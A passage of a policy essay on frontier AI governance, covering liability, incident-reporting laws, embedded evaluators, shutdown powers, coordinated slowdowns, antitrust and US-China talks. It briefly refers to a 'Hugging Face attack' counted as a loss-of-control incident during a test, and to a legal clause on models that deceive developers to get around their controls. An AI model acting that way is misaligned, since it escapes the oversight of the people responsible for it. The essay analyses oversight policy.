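Lawsuits can cost much more, because damages grow with the harm. Amodei wants any federal law to leave existing liability in place, so that a company pays when it fails to take reasonable care, even if it has complied with every regulation. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

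In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. If the state wins a large award, developers will start to pay for near misses, as Weil hoped courts would make them do. The case had barely begun in early December.

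### Making conduct visible

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days. Stix and colleagues note that these include loss of control, though under the law it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it may well fall outside the loss-of-control clause, although regulators could learn more from it than from many accidents that injured people.

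New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits. Anthropic backed all three measures, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Audits matter because a company that writes its own reports can satisfy the law without revealing much. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as its real policy. He also doubts that audits will achieve much unless someone decides what a report must contain and when it is good enough.

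Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, with access similar to an employee's, to see what it would leave out of a report. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first such arrangement. Since October, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question.

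Redactions can still remove a great deal, as happened with METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, though METR was able to tell readers how extensive the redactions were. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish anything.

Critics also question the evaluators' independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. The article also claims that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* instead describes the money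 as at least $1 billion that each company expects to invest in AI safety, but it confirms that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

OpenAI, which had promised to match Anthropic's commitment, signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but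 thinks they fall short of OpenAI's promise.

Outside evaluators learn much of what they know from AI companies' staff, who may be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story copied by Formosa Deportiva, reports that two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. A law could protect such conversations and set the terms of evaluators' access, which each company now negotiates for itself.

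### The power to stop a model

An evaluator who finds a dangerous fault in a model can publish the finding but can't stop the company from using the model, whereas the US government sometimes can. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. But export controls are meant to keep technology away from other countries, and they don't require a developer to show that it can control its own model.

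Amodei wants a power designed for that purpose, similar to the aviation rule that an aircraft must pass inspection before it carries passengers. In June Anthropic proposed a federal agency that could block or withdraw models, and in November Amodei extended the idea to training and internal use. This matters because a rule about commercial releases would not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.

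The American Conservative objects that heavy regulation would stifle new companies and leave a cartel of rich ones. Anthropic's June framework would partly address this by covering only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would therefore be exempt unless it spent that much on research. But the computing needed to build a dangerous model will probably fall, so an exempt developer could eventually build one. Anthropic proposes reviewing the thresholds every year and eventually basing them on what models can do.

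Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. The bill would create an emergency power to shut models down, bring the reporting duties of SB 53 and RAISE into federal law, and permanently prevent states from enforcing their own. Mowshowitz, who had not yet studied the bill in full, warns in *AI #179 Part 2* that one Commerce Department official would be in charge of enforcement, and that nobody else could act if that official took no interest. Amodei would let states go further than federal law in most areas.

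Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, with no option for regulators to approve it, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Neither bill had become law by early December. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more willing to pass a law on AI development, but President Trump could veto it.

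### Slowing down together

In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of automated AI research. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed for a deliberate slowdown, but it doesn't ask anyone to stop. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the problem behind the letter is that no lab can risk slowing down alone.

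Amodei turned the request into a plan on 12 September. Each company would first admit embedded evaluators, which it can do without anyone else's agreement. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). The plan was easy to support at that stage because it didn't yet specify how much anyone would have to slow down.

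The November essay proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Human researchers could study the new model during the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, in which it may still use the model for safety and security work.

A fixed wait has a larger effect when research is faster. The table assumes that each generation of models builds the next and that no work on the successor happens during the wait.

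| Time to build a generation | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90% of the original | 57% |
| 30 days | 68% | 25% |

Even if AI could build its successor in an afternoon, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year. The 14-day wait in Anthropic's trial is a much weaker limit, since it would allow 26. In practice both waits would slow research less than the table suggests, because older models could keep working on the successor. A company could also try to avoid the wait by claiming that its new model was only a minor improvement.

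President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that nobody can enforce the one-page document in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord specifies no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test.

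The accord may still have some effect. It leaves open the possibility that its terms will become law, and American consumer protection law already lets officials pursue companies that mislead customers about their practices. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A federal task force that Trump announced in October had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report is therefore due at the start of February.

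### What competition law may forbid

Rival companies that agreed to develop AI more slowly might violate the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a slowdown as a restriction of output, like an agreement between oil companies to pump less. If the court saw it as a "naked" restraint, one with no purpose except to limit production, it would find the agreement illegal without considering any benefit to safety. If the restraint was part of a legitimate joint project, the court would weigh the benefits against the harm to competition.

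Agreements between companies to delay new models warrant antitrust scrutiny, because the companies could keep charging high prices for old models and use safety as an excuse. A statute that protects joint research would shield such agreements only partly. Holland & Knight suggests that rivals would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. But with separate timetables, they would still be under the same pressure to race.

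Amodei has asked for government mediation or an exemption from competition law. Legislation would be simpler, because companies bound by the same legal speed limit don't need to agree on one among themselves. American law also generally protects rivals that lobby together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition between them.

### Checking that others have slowed

A company has little reason to keep a promise to slow down if its rivals can secretly break theirs. Suppose two companies each need 120 days to build a generation of AI and agree to wait 90 days between generations, but one secretly skips the wait. After 420 days, the honest company has finished two generations and the cheater is halfway through its fourth. If an inspector discovers the breach within 30 days, the cheater is at most a month ahead. The honest company can then risk taking part even if it doesn't trust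 its rival.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* doubts that such checks are possible. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improvement is the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the AI frontier, even though everyone wants to control its pace.

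A waiting period avoids part of this problem, since inspectors don't have to measure how quickly a model is improving, only find out when its training ended and which research jobs have used it since. An evaluator inside the company could check both in the company's records, if they are complete and the evaluator can see all the computers. That is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the basis of any promise to slow down. The method works much less well between hostile governments, which are unlikely to give foreign inspectors an employee's access to their most valuable technology.

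### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to discuss AI but not to slow its development. After a summit in September, they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which differ mainly in that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The next exchange was due in November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

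Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even a hotline would require each government to first make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. In the United States, the duty to report comes from state laws such as SB 53, so a federal reporting law would help the talks as well as domestic oversight. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's modest results may be close to the most that current US-China relations allow.

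The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in Amodei's wish to slow America down while widening its lead over China. It cites a model of a two-country race, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the trailing country may sprint when the leader pauses. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe persuades that country to stop, but cutting off its chips does not. There is also less room for agreement as the winner's advantage grows, so officials who insist that winning is everything make a deal harder to reach.

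Amodei could reply that a country with fewer chips can't develop AI as fast, even if it wants to race. Export controls might therefore protect a short American slowdown. A longer one would need China's cooperation, and sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack is an easy way to make China more afraid of a catastrophe.

### Making second place worth more

Developers would also have less reason to rush if they lost less by coming second (lower "enmity" in the 2013 race model). Sharing the gains can reduce enmity, but only if it narrows the gap between winner and loser.

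Suppose that two equally matched companies compete for a prize of 100, that the loser still earns 20, and that neither knows how capable either of them is. With the model's capability range µ set at 1, its formula gives these results:

| Arrangement | Winner ends up with | Loser ends up with | Enmity | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100 | 20 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
| Both pay half their profits in tax | 50 | 10 | 0.8 | 37.5% |
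| Both give away half of any profit above 40 | 70 | 20 | 0.71 | 30% |
| Both put half their profits in a pool and split it equally | 80 | 40 | 0.5 | 0% |

The flat tax changes nothing in this model because second place is still worth a fifth of first. It could discourage a company from taking risks if the company has something else to lose in a disaster, such as an existing business, because a smaller prize would be less worth the risk. Giving away part of very large profits resembles the "windfall clause" that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, under which developers would promise in advance to donate a share of any extreme profits from AI. Such donations narrow the gap between first and second place a little, because only the winner earns enough to pay.

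Pooling has the largest effect, though the zero in the last row results from the model's simplicity. A real company could still cut corners out of pride or carelessness. Pooling would also weaken a company's incentive to build something useful, because the company would give its rival 25 cents of every extra dollar it earned. Competition law exists to prevent competitors from splitting their profits, so a government would have to authorise the arrangement. Neither the accord nor Amodei's five principles for legislation includes such an arrangement.
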